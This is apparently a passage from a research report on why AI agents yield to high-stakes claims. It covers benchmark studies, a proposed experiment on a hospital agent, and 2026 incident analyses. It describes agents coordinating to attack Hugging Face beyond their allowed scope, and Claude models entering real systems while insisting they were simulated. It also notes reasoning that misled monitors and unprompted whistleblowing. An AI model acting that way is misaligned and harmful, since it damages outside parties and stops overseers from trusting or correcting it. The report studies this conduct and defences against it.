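The support agents' job was easier because they had an explicit instruction to refuse and a system message that settled whether the user qualified. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* found much weaker rule-following under appeals to a deadline, but the operator had not told those models to enforce the rules. The hospital agent does have an explicit limit, but it also faces a reason to make an exception. The support agents did not, since nobody told them that someone would die if they refused to change the email address.

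### Why a high d′ would not rule out fanaticism

Most of the open models that Basta and colleagues tested are plausibly credulous, because support they could not check made them more willing to concede and often worse at telling when they should. Credulity is less obvious in the strongest models, which could tell well when they were able to rework a question or draw on a speaker's history. An unlock request from an unknown account allows neither, so these models' scores probably overstate how well they would judge it.

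None of these experiments varied the size of the claimed catastrophe, so none could detect fanaticism. An agent that maximises expected value lowers its threshold for complying as the stakes rise. Suppose the hospital agent has a d′ of 1.7, about the same as the GPT-6 models', that one message in 200 is genuine, and that opening the file wrongly loses 0.05 lives on average. If the messages mention three lives, then at the best threshold the agent opens the file for 56% of the genuine messages and 6% of the false ones. If they mention 3,000 lives and the agent still assumes that one in 200 is genuine, it opens the file for 99% of the false ones, even though it can tell genuine messages from false ones as well as before.

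## Does compliance grow with the size of the claimed stakes?

Whether claiming more lives helps someone who wants the hospital agent to unlock a file depends on why the agent complies.

A fanatical agent whose credence in the claim stays the same will comply if the claimed stakes are large enough. A credulous agent should comply less often as the story becomes absurd, because three dying patients are easier to believe in than 10³⁰ lives, which is over a hundred billion billion times the number of people now alive. A deferential agent responds to who is asking and how they phrase the request, so the size of the stakes should hardly matter.

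The first two predictions depend on how the model's credence changes with the size of the claimed stakes, so experimenters learn little from varying the stakes unless they also know what probability the model assigns to the outcome.

### When the stakes are part of the scenario

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *ContextAdapt*, gave twelve models dilemmas about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. They wrote low-stakes and high-stakes versions of each dilemma and made sure professional rules required the same action in both. Three language models judged whether the answers followed those rules.

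The median difference between high-stakes and low-stakes scores was close to zero across 144 combinations of twelve models, four professions and three values. But in 43 combinations the scores differed by more than 20 percentage points. Models did better at high stakes in 38 of those (26.4% of all combinations) and worse in five. The largest gap was in medical honesty, where Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% when the information at issue had serious consequences and 8.8% when the consequences seemed minor.

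Medical confidentiality is closer to the unlock request, because the correct answer was to keep the information private. Ten of the twelve models did worse at high stakes. Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 92.5% to 30%, and Command A's from 96.2% to 53.8%. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that models become more willing to disclose information as the possible harm looks more severe, which would explain the results for both honesty and confidentiality.

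These models complied more when the stakes were higher, but they may not have been multiplying the stakes by their probability. Medical rules allow a doctor to break confidentiality to prevent serious harm, and the models may have applied such a rule with too low a threshold for "serious". An agent with that threshold would comply more often as the stakes rose from trivial to grave, but not as they rose further, because three deaths and three billion deaths both exceed it. A test with only two levels of stakes can't distinguish that pattern from a steady rise. The scenarios also presented the stakes as facts, so the models had no reason to suspect a lie.

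In *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025), models acted as managers and chose between an option that met a business goal but hurt people and a harmless option that missed the goal. The harm affected either 5% or 15% of the people involved, and the business gain was either 10% or 50%.

Every model avoided harm more often when the harm affected more people. A larger gain made GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Qwen models more willing to cause harm, but it hardly affected GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Those two may have been following something close to a fixed rule. Sonnet 4 avoided hurting people 96% of the time, and it took the harmful option just 13% of the time even when that option would damage only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture.

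Even the models that responded to the gain were not necessarily calculating expected value. When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to achieve the goal because nothing else mattered, Gemini's rate of avoiding harm fell from 56% to under 1%, though the instruction gave no information about the size of the gain. Stronger wording had added little when users disputed models' answers, perhaps because it only made those users sound more insistent, whereas this instruction changed what the model was told to do. *ManagerBench* also varied the stakes only fivefold, and the gains were in business performance, not lives.

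Spelling out consequences can affect a model's response even when their size stays the same. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option broke a moral rule, along with reworded versions. Some versions spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, such as preventing a greater loss of life. Others described the victims' suffering vividly or replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member.

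Most of these changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Spelling out the consequences had the largest effect on average, although it had the smallest in a small survey of people. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors. The researchers meant to keep the outcomes the same, so an agent that only counted lives should have given the same answer each time, unless the original wording had left it unsure what breaking the rule would achieve. This suggests that a high-stakes claim could work partly by drawing attention to the stakes, regardless of the number claimed.

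### What gambles show about the rule

Gambles test the decision rule more directly. The experimenter states the odds, so the model doesn't have to judge whether anyone is telling the truth.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered nine models choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Most of the newer models stayed close to expected value, even when the gamble was about crops or medical care instead of money. They also engaged less with the scenario when explaining their choices. When its choice followed expected value, GPT-4o never engaged with the scenario in 35% of its explanations, compared with 93% for GPT-5.6. Claude Opus 5 was an exception to the expected-value pattern and was strongly cautious in six of thirteen realistic scenarios.

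In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) found similar behaviour in even-odds bets of up to £12. Five of the nine models whose choices they analysed took the bet at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value, and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower.

So some models do seem to multiply probabilities by payoffs, as the fanaticism explanation requires. But very different rules give the same answer in bets like these:

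| Rule | Value of a 1 in 2 chance of saving 20 lives | Value of a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives |
|---|---|---|
| Plain expected value | 10 | 10 billion |
| Expected value, ignoring chances below one in a billion | 10 | 0 |
| Expected value, counting no outcome as more than 10 billion lives | 10 | 0.0000000001 |

The first gamble is better than saving nine people for certain under all three rules, but the second gamble is the better choice only under plain expected value. An experiment with even odds can't distinguish these rules, however many bets it includes.

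Mikaelson and colleagues report that four leading models grew more cautious about gambles as the sums increased from $10 to $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 valued an even chance of $5 million or $15 million at about $7.6 million, 24% below the gamble's average payoff, compared with a 10% discount at the $10 scale. Partly for this reason, the researchers don't conclude that any model maximises expected value as a general policy. They say that extreme payoffs at very low probabilities still need to be studied.

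If that trend continued, it would be evidence against fanaticism about large gains, but it is less reassuring about warnings of harm. In the gambles, the cautious choice is to take the sure payment, but an agent that reads about dying patients may think the cautious choice is to open the file.

The coin game with infinite expected winnings is closer to Pascal's mugging, because much of its expected value comes from enormous prizes that almost nobody wins. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models how much they would pay to play. 25 or 26 models named a finite amount, with a median of $20 or $10, depending on a setting that controls how random the answers are.

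Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected winnings, so a player who counts only the first twenty tosses, ignoring every prize with less than about a one-in-a-million chance, would bid $20. A player who ignores chances below about one in a thousand would bid $10. The models may have reached these figures in some other way, but they did not bid like agents that let very unlikely, enormous prizes dominate their decisions.

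Most of the models did follow expected value when it was finite. Huang and colleagues also offered a version of the game that stopped after 20 tosses and had an expected value of $21. They classed 25 or 26 of the 28 models as bidding according to that figure. Many models therefore offered more for the shortened game than for the original, although it can never pay more. When the researchers asked models to work out the original game's expected value before bidding, 23 still named a finite amount. The other five came closest to fanaticism by naming an infinite one.

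Even the low bids are weak evidence of how the models respond when lives are at stake. An extra dollar matters less to someone who already has a million, which is a good reason not to pay much for a chance of an enormous prize. It is much less obvious that saving one more person matters less when a million others are safe. The coin game is also famous, so the models may have learned from their training data what people usually bid.

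### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Experimenters could send the hospital agent the same unlock request many times, changing only the number of lives and the sender's record. The sender would claim that 3, 3,000, 3 billion or 10³⁰ lives were at stake. The operator would tell the agent that earlier emergency messages from this account had been genuine 19 times in 20, half the time or once in 200. With 100 runs of each of the 12 combinations, a compliance rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The experimenters could also vary what the sender stands to gain, as Wu and colleagues did in their study of recommendations.

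A good record would not make every claim from the same account believable. If a nurse who had always been honest about patients suddenly wrote that 10³⁰ lives were at stake, the most likely explanation might be that someone had stolen the account. The experimenters would therefore have to measure the agent's credence for every combination of record and claimed stakes.

They should ask separate copies of the model for that credence, because rating the messages first made the models in Kanaan and colleagues' experiment somewhat more cautious. They could follow *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), which asks for probabilities and decisions separately, then states the same decision threshold in different ways. For example, it tells a model to act if the probability is above 33%, tells it that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offers it an equivalent bet. An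 agent that maximises expected utility would treat these instructions as equivalent, so a model whose choices differ between them is responding to the wording.

A model's stated credences can be a good guide to how it acts. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to accept contracts, and their choices were approximately rational given the chances of success they stated. But few models have had practice distinguishing a chance of one in a billion from one in 10²⁰. For some copies, the operator should therefore supply the probability and an instruction to treat it as reliable.

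One in a million is a natural figure to try, but it can't separate the explanations by itself. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of that size. If there really were a one-in-a-million chance of saving three billion people, opening the file would save 3,000 lives in expectation, and a sensible agent might well do it. The experiment also needs a much smaller probability, such as one in 10²⁰. The table shows the expected number of lives saved in each case:

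| Chance the operator gives | 3 lives | 3,000 lives | 3 billion lives | 10³⁰ lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 0.015 | 15 | 15 million | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| 1 in a million | 0.000003 | 0.003 | 3,000 | 10²⁴ |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10 billion |

Opening the file still carries an expected loss of 0.05 lives, so a fanatical agent would comply wherever the figure is higher than that. The bottom right cell is the most informative because a fanatical agent and an agent whose only fault is credulity would both accept that the claim there is almost certainly false, but only the fanatical agent would comply.

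The explanations make these predictions:

| Condition | Credulity | Fanaticism | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim grows and the agent judges its probability | complies less as its credence falls | complies more, unless credence falls as fast as the claim grows | little change |
| The sender's record gets worse | complies less, if it takes the record into account | needs a larger claim before complying | little change if role and wording stay the same |
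| The claim grows while the chance stays at 1 in a million | may start complying | starts complying | little change |
| The claim grows while the chance stays at 1 in 10²⁰ | keeps refusing | starts complying at 10³⁰ lives | little change |
| The agent's credence when it complies | high, if it judged the claim itself | possibly tiny | high or low |

The predictions in the credulity column assume that the agent accepts the operator's figure and that its decision rule is sound. An agent could be both credulous and fanatical. It would then assign too high a probability when left to judge for itself, and still comply after the operator corrected that probability.

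Large numbers might also affect a model for reasons unrelated to credulity or expected-value reasoning. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), five commercial models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Multiplying every payoff by the same factor changed how often the models cooperated, often in opposite directions, even though it doesn't change which strategy is best. The hospital experiment therefore needs some runs in which the harm of opening the file grows by the same factor as the number of lives claimed. If the probability is fixed, a fanatical agent should behave the same way in all these runs.

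Each message should also arrive in a separate conversation, because a real message usually gives only one figure for the stakes. Marks and Vollberg asked models how it would feel to win or lose various sums. When models rated the sums one at a time, the fitted curves showed that a tenfold larger sum produced a feeling only 1.02 to 2.3 times as strong. When two of the models rated many sums together, their ratings became nearly proportional to the money. These ratings did not reliably explain the models' choices, but they suggest that an agent might treat 3,000 lives and 3 billion much alike unless it saw both figures together.

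If the agent ignored the number, the experimenters would want to know whether it was able to use the number at all. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes prompts that tell a model to calculate the expected value of each option and choose the better one. In one worked example, losing 50 for certain is better than a 20% chance of losing 300, which has an expected loss of 60. If the agent started complying with the 10³⁰-life claim only after getting such instructions, it could follow the fanatical rule but would not do so by default.

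The experimenters should also word the largest claim carefully, because a model that reads about powers from outside the universe may recognise Pascal's mugging and repeat what philosophers have written about it. A story about an engineered plague and the generations who would never be born would be less likely to prompt this. They should choose a request that the agent sometimes refuses when three lives are at stake, because an agent that already complies every time can't comply more often as the number of lives grows.

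No published study appears to have varied both the number of lives claimed and the reliability of the speaker. Huang and colleagues offered models vast payoffs, but the odds were known and the models did not have to judge a speaker's reliability.

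## Which explanation fits the recorded incidents and tests

The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show how agents reasoned when their actions could harm real people, though nobody fixed the odds or varied the number of lives at stake. They are only indirect evidence about high-stakes claims, because no stranger told these agents that millions would die.

### Agents urging one another on

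In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit one specified flaw in a target program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag as proof. Its instructions said that any other method would count as a failure. Some tasks were probably impossible, though nobody had intended that. OpenAI's technical report says 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

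Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research studied about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts and found that agents often knew the attack was out of bounds (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, added "task impossible, peers doing it" and carried on.

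Most agents in the attack seem to have been trying to pass their own test, not yielding to a high-stakes claim. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the program that would score them and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 had a direct assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Credulity doesn't explain their behavior, because the investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. Fanaticism doesn't either, because the agents weren't chasing a vast, improbable payoff.

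Deference to other agents probably contributed to the incident. OpenAI attributes it to impossible tasks, the models' persistence and messages from peers that drew them away from their goal. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes the habit spread to unofficial channels. Once, an agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed. The reason may have persuaded the first agent, but it had asked for permission before hearing any objection.

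Some agents also faced pressure more like a high-stakes claim. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had worked out the flag by a shortcut. They called such agents "poisoned", and recruiters urged the poisoned agents to run experiments that would probably ruin their own test but might reveal how the scoring worked.

One poisoned agent, KAM1196A, promised to run such an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent told it to go ahead, saying KAM1196A had no score left to lose and the result "saves hundreds", apparently meaning hundreds of other agents' tests. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness favoured going ahead. It concluded: "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice". It seems to have decided to run the experiment, but the investigators couldn't confirm that the experiment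 took place.

This sounds like expected-value reasoning, but it didn't rely on a tiny probability. If the experiment had a one in ten chance of helping 300 agents, it would help 30 on average while sacrificing one that expected to fail anyway. KAM1196A's mistake was assuming that it would fail and so had little to lose. OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts, so a poisoned agent could have passed just by submitting the flag it had worked out.

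Credulity therefore fits this case better than fanaticism, although the agents had some grounds for their belief. They took it from their reading of the published paper on the test, then repeated it to one another. A second agent gave in to similar pressure even though it had a very large budget left, because it thought its prospects might already be close to nothing.

Agents also believed a false warning about when their workspaces would be restarted. One agent noticed the interval between two waves of these resets and predicted when the next would come. The warning was urgent and hard to check, and it persuaded other agents to speed up their plans, but no wave came at the predicted time. The agents already meant to carry out those plans, so the warning only made them act sooner.

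Another agent considered tampering with the scoring process but dropped the plan after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20% to its own task. Agents in this incident could evidently compare risks and benefits, but they did so with ordinary probabilities.

### Models told that nothing was real

A model can also go wrong by trusting an assurance that nothing is at stake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. In their prompts, the people running the exercises described a fictional target and told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Because the assurance came from them, it deserved much more initial trust than a message from an unknown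 account.

Claude Mythos 5 kept assuming that the systems it was dealing with weren't real long after the evidence suggested they were. The model published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. It then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a real security company's database. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident to separate copies of the model, they judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way only 1% of the time.

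Suppose Mythos 5 had started with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the assurance was wrong, then saw ten independent signs that were each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Those signs would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, bringing them to about 59 to 1 in favor of the real internet. Signs from one elaborate simulation wouldn't be independent, so the true figure would be lower. But the model never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

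So far this looks like misplaced trust. An agent that gave weight to small chances of serious harm might still have stopped. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. If breaking into a real company is 1,000 times as bad as failing an exercise, stopping is better whenever the probability is above about 1 in 1,000, and even 1% is ten times that. A fanatical agent would also have stopped, unless it imagined an equally large benefit from continuing.

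When Mythos 5 admitted in follow-up questioning that its actions might do real harm, it stopped or scaled them back only 7% of the time. In 56% of cases, it fell back on insisting that everything was simulated.

But credulity may not be the whole explanation, because changing what the model said about its surroundings often did not change what it did. Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real and reran the transcript from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the added evidence. A direct statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

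A defender of the credulity explanation could say that the model still thought a real target unlikely until it saw that statement. In that case, the model would have needed near certainty that the target was real before stopping, which is a separate fault from believing the assurance.

The model's commitment to its plan also seems to have shaped its beliefs. Shortly after committing, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in about 88% of answers, but by the time it published the package, it did so in almost none. In another test, Anthropic reminded the model to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, but only 40% if three more turns of its own work followed the reminder. Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness.

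Beliefs mattered more in the second incident, which involved an unreleased research model. After its assigned target shut down, the model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that the internet was a complete replica. It labelled 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, whereas a separate copy that saw them one at a time labelled 66% that way. The original model later recognised a real company's name and stopped attacking that company.

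Anthropic reran that moment many times, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It stopped every time if the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never if they started it with one that everything was simulated. An agent misled by a false belief should behave this way, although wanting to finish the task may have encouraged the belief. When Anthropic offered a way to end the task without penalty, the model took it in every run within four turns of finding its target gone.

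Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It attacked a company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. In 89% of its answers it acknowledged that the company was real, and in 75% it said it was authorised to access the system. Nobody had told it that it was authorised, but it inferred permission from the name and from being able to reach the site. Yet when Anthropic asked for probabilities, it put the chance that the company was unrelated to the exercise at 25% on average.

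Adding a registration record that made the company look more real barely changed how often the agent acted against the site, from 69% to 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, mostly actions that only read information, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. An unchecked belief about permission therefore caused much of this behavior. An agent that gave due weight to a one in four chance that it was attacking an unrelated company would have checked first.

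In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its target and tried to quit eight times, but a fault kept it in the exercise. It then attacked outside systems it took to be part of the exercise. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others. It also built a simulated exercise resembling the incidents, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after saying, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

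### Reporting wrongdoing

Agents sometimes act on evidence of serious harm without anyone asking them to. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that, in testing, the model often locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police when it found apparent evidence of grave wrongdoing. It did this when it had suitable tools and instructions to take initiative. Anthropic warned that this could misfire if people gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

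That warning is about credulity, since someone could plant false documents and let the agent draw its own conclusion. Deference fits less well because nobody had asked the model to report anything, although the instruction to take initiative somewhat encouraged it. But the behaviour doesn't prove credulity. Detailed internal documents are better evidence than one message from a stranger, and a careful agent might also act on them if the harm were serious enough.

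In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one model to test another in invented scenarios. According to the accompanying report, models sometimes tried to blow the whistle on plainly harmless conduct, such as releasing clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Fully believing the evidence would not justify reporting this conduct, and neither would multiplying the probability by the harm, because the harm is zero.

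The report suggested that models were following a familiar story about corporate misconduct. That would be compliance without belief or calculation, triggered by a story rather than a person's request. A message about dying patients might affect the hospital agent similarly, by resembling stories in which breaking a rule is right.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face saw real wrongdoing and reported none of it. Wijk and colleagues searched all the agents' transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a human. Some agents thought reporting was not their task, while others saw no obvious way to do it and didn't look for one. These were different models with different instructions, so they aren't directly comparable to Claude Opus 4. Still, an agent that consistently acted on small chances of serious harm would have had a strong reason to look for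 a way to tell someone.

### Refusing to save millions

Some earlier chatbots refused to approve a minor offence even when the stated stakes were enormous. In 2023 ChatGPT answered no when a user asked whether it would be acceptable to say a racial slur if that were the only way to stop a nuclear bomb from killing millions of people. In 2024 Google's Gemini gave a similar answer about misgendering a celebrity to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

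The questions stipulated that the offence would save everyone, so the models did not have to decide whether to believe a claim or weigh a small probability against large stakes. Anyone who counted lives at all would have approved of the offence. The most likely explanation is that training against offensive language had produced a rule that the models applied whatever the consequences.

These answers count against the idea that chatbots of that period generally maximised expected value, but they are weak evidence about agents today. The models were answering hypothetical questions rather than acting, and people shared the replies because they were absurd.

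### How far to trust what a model writes

The simulation incidents show how misleading a model's explanation of its own behavior can be. When Anthropic first described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it thought Claude had attacked real systems because Claude believed they were simulated, which is what Claude repeatedly said in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

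Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It admitted possible harm in 13% of answers to ordinary follow-up questions and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note. Anthropic also tested new AI monitors that read models' reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

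Anthropic also used an interpretability tool to examine the model's internal states. For 44 of the 234 actions where the written reasoning called the environment simulated, the tool described those states as showing that the environment was real. If the tool was right, the model had information that it didn't put into words. But the tool can invent explanations, and Anthropic considers this evidence weak.

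Rerunning a transcript with one thing changed gives better evidence of what caused an action than the model's explanations do. Such reruns showed that explicit signs about permission stopped Opus 4.7 while signs that the company was real did not, which its explanations could not have established. The method has limits, because the model is continuing from a record of earlier misbehaviour and the edits may look artificial.

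In the Hugging Face transcripts, agents wrote openly about cheating and tampering, and they seem to have assumed that the automated scorer wouldn't read their reasoning. That makes it easier to believe they knew they were breaking the rules. Their stated motives are less certain, because Wijk and colleagues had to sort through the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, which often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

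The investigators also couldn't query the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, so they couldn't, for example, replay KAM1196A's decision with the number of beneficiaries cut from hundreds to two. The agent's appeal to a "rational expected aggregate" may have been its actual reason, or it may have been a respectable way to describe giving in to a peer.

No documented case appears to show a model explicitly multiplying a tiny probability by a vast payoff and acting on the result. KAM1196A's decision comes closest, but it involved neither a tiny probability nor a vast payoff. This is only weak evidence against fanaticism, because few recorded incidents involved an improbable claim of vast stakes that an agent could act on.

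| Case | What the system was told, and how credible it was | Stakes claimed | Its stated reasoning | What it did | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Operator: use only the specified flaw. Peers: join in. Agents knew it was out of scope | Passing a test | The task was impossible and peers were doing it | About 700 agents joined | Pursuit of their own goal, with some deference |
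| KAM1196A, 2026 | A peer said it had no score to lose; this was plausible but false | Hundreds of other agents' tests | Sacrifice was rational and fair | Apparently agreed to ruin its own test | Credulity or deference |
| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | No internet access; credible at first, then contradicted by evidence | None | Everything was simulated | Published a malicious package and entered a real database | Misplaced trust, sustained by commitment to the task |
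| Research model, 2026 | The same assurance | None | The internet was a replica | Attacked outside systems, then stopped | Misplaced trust |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 | The same assurance, but it recognised a real company | None | The company was part of the exercise | Took and altered user data | Unchecked belief about permission |
| Claude Opus 4 tests, 2025 | Detailed evidence of wrongdoing that it could not fully check | Serious harm | Wrongdoing called for bold action | Locked out users or contacted outsiders | Credulity possible, but not established |
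| Petri tests, 2025 | Plainly harmless conduct described as wrongdoing | None | Apparently followed a familiar story | Sometimes tried to report it | Neither belief nor calculation |
| Chatbots, 2023–24 | A minor offence would certainly save millions, by stipulation | Millions of lives | The offence was never acceptable | Refused to approve it | A rigid rule |

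## What better-calibrated trust would fix

Several agents in the 2026 incidents acted on false beliefs they had not properly checked. If misplaced trust is also why agents yield to high-stakes claims, they need better estimates of who is telling the truth. Researchers have tried to improve these estimates with software around the model, outside checks and training. Their experiments covered ordinary advice, factual disputes and account requests, but none involved a claim of vast stakes.

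### The vigilance harness

*Under the Influence*, which found that models follow advice they themselves rate as harmful, also tested a repair called a vigilance harness. A harness is software that controls what a model sees and what happens to its answers. At each decision, this one sends the model three separate queries:

1. The first contains the advice, and the model reduces it to a single action, such as following a particular link.
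2. The second contains that action but not the advice. The model rates the action on the original experiment's scale, from −1 (worst) to 1 (best).
3. The third contains neither the advice nor the rating, and the model picks the action it would take by itself.

The harness keeps a trust score *t* for the adviser, which starts at 0.5. It converts the rating *v* into *h*, the likelihood of such a rating if the adviser is helpful, and treats 1 − *h* as the likelihood if the adviser is malicious. Bayes' rule then gives the level of trust that the rating would justify:

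h = (1 + v) ÷ 2

justified trust = h × t ÷ [h × t + (1 − h) × (1 − t)]

The harness moves only part of the way to that level. How far depends on a step size *s* and on how extreme the rating was:

new t = t + s × |v| × (justified trust − t)

Finally, the harness compares this trust, *t*, with *c*, an estimate of how often the model succeeds without advice. An action scores *c* if the model picked it unaided, *t* if the adviser recommended it, and *c* + *t* if both did. The harness takes the action with the highest score, so when the model and the adviser disagree, the agent follows the advice only if *t* is greater than *c*.

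The experimenters set *s* at 0.5. Suppose an action gets a rating of −0.473, the average for malicious advice. Then *h* is 0.2635, and so is the justified trust, because *t* started at 0.5:

new t = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.473 × (0.2635 − 0.5) ≈ 0.44

For a rating of +0.537, the average for helpful advice:

new t = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.537 × (0.7685 − 0.5) ≈ 0.57

An agent with a competence of 0.7, about average for these models, ignores the advice both times. The adviser would need four ratings of +0.537 in a row to raise trust above 0.7, which can't happen when the agent makes only one purchase.

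### What the harness gains and loses

The experimenters compared the harness with a warning in the system prompt. The warning told the agent that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative, and that it should follow the recommendation only if it believed it was correct. The models' average success rates were:

| | No repair | Warning | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious advice | 31% | 49% | 67% |
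| Helpful advice | 91% | 76% | 74% |

The harness lowered the models' success rate by 17.2 percentage points when the advice was helpful, and the warning lowered it by 15.6. But the harness raised success by 36.4 points under malicious advice, about twice the warning's 18.1. Without any advice the models succeeded 71% of the time, so the harness made them perform roughly as if nobody had advised them.

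On these figures, the harness raises overall success only if more than about 32% of advisers are malicious, and the warning only if more than about 46% are. Most deployed agents probably encounter a far smaller share of malicious advisers, but a harness could still be worthwhile if following bad advice did much more damage than missing good advice. The harness also used more output tokens (the units of text a model produces) than the warning did.

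The competence setting matters a lot. Trust starts at 0.5, and a single rating can't move it below 0.25 or above 0.75. With competence set at 0.2, an agent therefore follows the first piece of advice no matter how low it rates that advice, which is probably why success under malicious advice fell to 1.4% at that setting. A setting of 0.5 looks like a better compromise for shopping and code merging, where success was 93% and 100% with helpful advice and 58% and 55% with malicious advice.

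In web navigation, the same setting cut the success rate with helpful advice to 33%. The models rated the right next website only +0.049 on average, so the ratings gave the harness little basis for accepting honest advice. The ratings were also less accurate in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The warning protected agents from malicious advice better than the harness did in that game.

The harness would probably stop the hospital agent from opening the restricted file, but for a poor reason. The rating query would include only the proposed action, opening a restricted file without sign-off, and not the dying patients. The rating would therefore be equally low for an honest nurse and a thief. In the experiments, the model could judge the code and the sales listings as well as the adviser's word, but the hospital agent has only the sender's word to judge.

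The results also don't show that credulity caused the original failures. The harness caps the stakes as well as correcting trust, because the rating scale stops at 1. A plan that might save a trillion lives can score no higher than a plan that would certainly save three. The final comparison between *t* and *c* doesn't multiply anything by a number of lives, so a fanatical model inside this harness would have little opportunity to act on a huge number. The harness would also help a deferential model, because the action that competes with the advice comes from a query in which nobody tells the model what to do.

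Experimenters could separate these effects by showing the agent its own rating and letting it choose. A credulous agent should then reject the bad advice. If it follows the advice anyway, the original improvement must have come from some other part of the harness.

### Judging before the message arrives

Keeping the advice away from the judgement seems to be a good idea whatever the cause. Pradhan and Goley found that models miss impossible statistics in a conversation even though they catch them in isolation. More thinking in the same conversation may not help. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reason step by step in the circle-counting game, the models moved further towards the other player's answer. They moved more than 60% of the way in three of four conditions, compared with a little over a third for people.

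In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) tried having an agent write down its main claims, the checks that support them and its confidence in each before reading a user's reply. If the user then complains about a claim in which the agent had confidence, the agent tests the complaint if it is specific. If it is vague, the agent keeps its work and asks which case failed. If the agent's confidence was low and the complaint is specific, the agent fixes the problem.

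In one set of code reviews, five Gemini models broke working code after a mistaken complaint in 9% to 28% of cases. When they made the written record before reading the complaint, none did so in more than 0.23% of cases. Writing the same record after reading the complaint helped very little, so the timing mattered more than the extra reflection. Bui also found that prompts telling agents to be stubborn protected correct work, but only by making them reject valid hints too. On a set of very hard academic questions, the record cut mistaken reversals from 70% to 15% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The strongest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, had less to gain, and its rate fell only from 7.5% to 6.2%.

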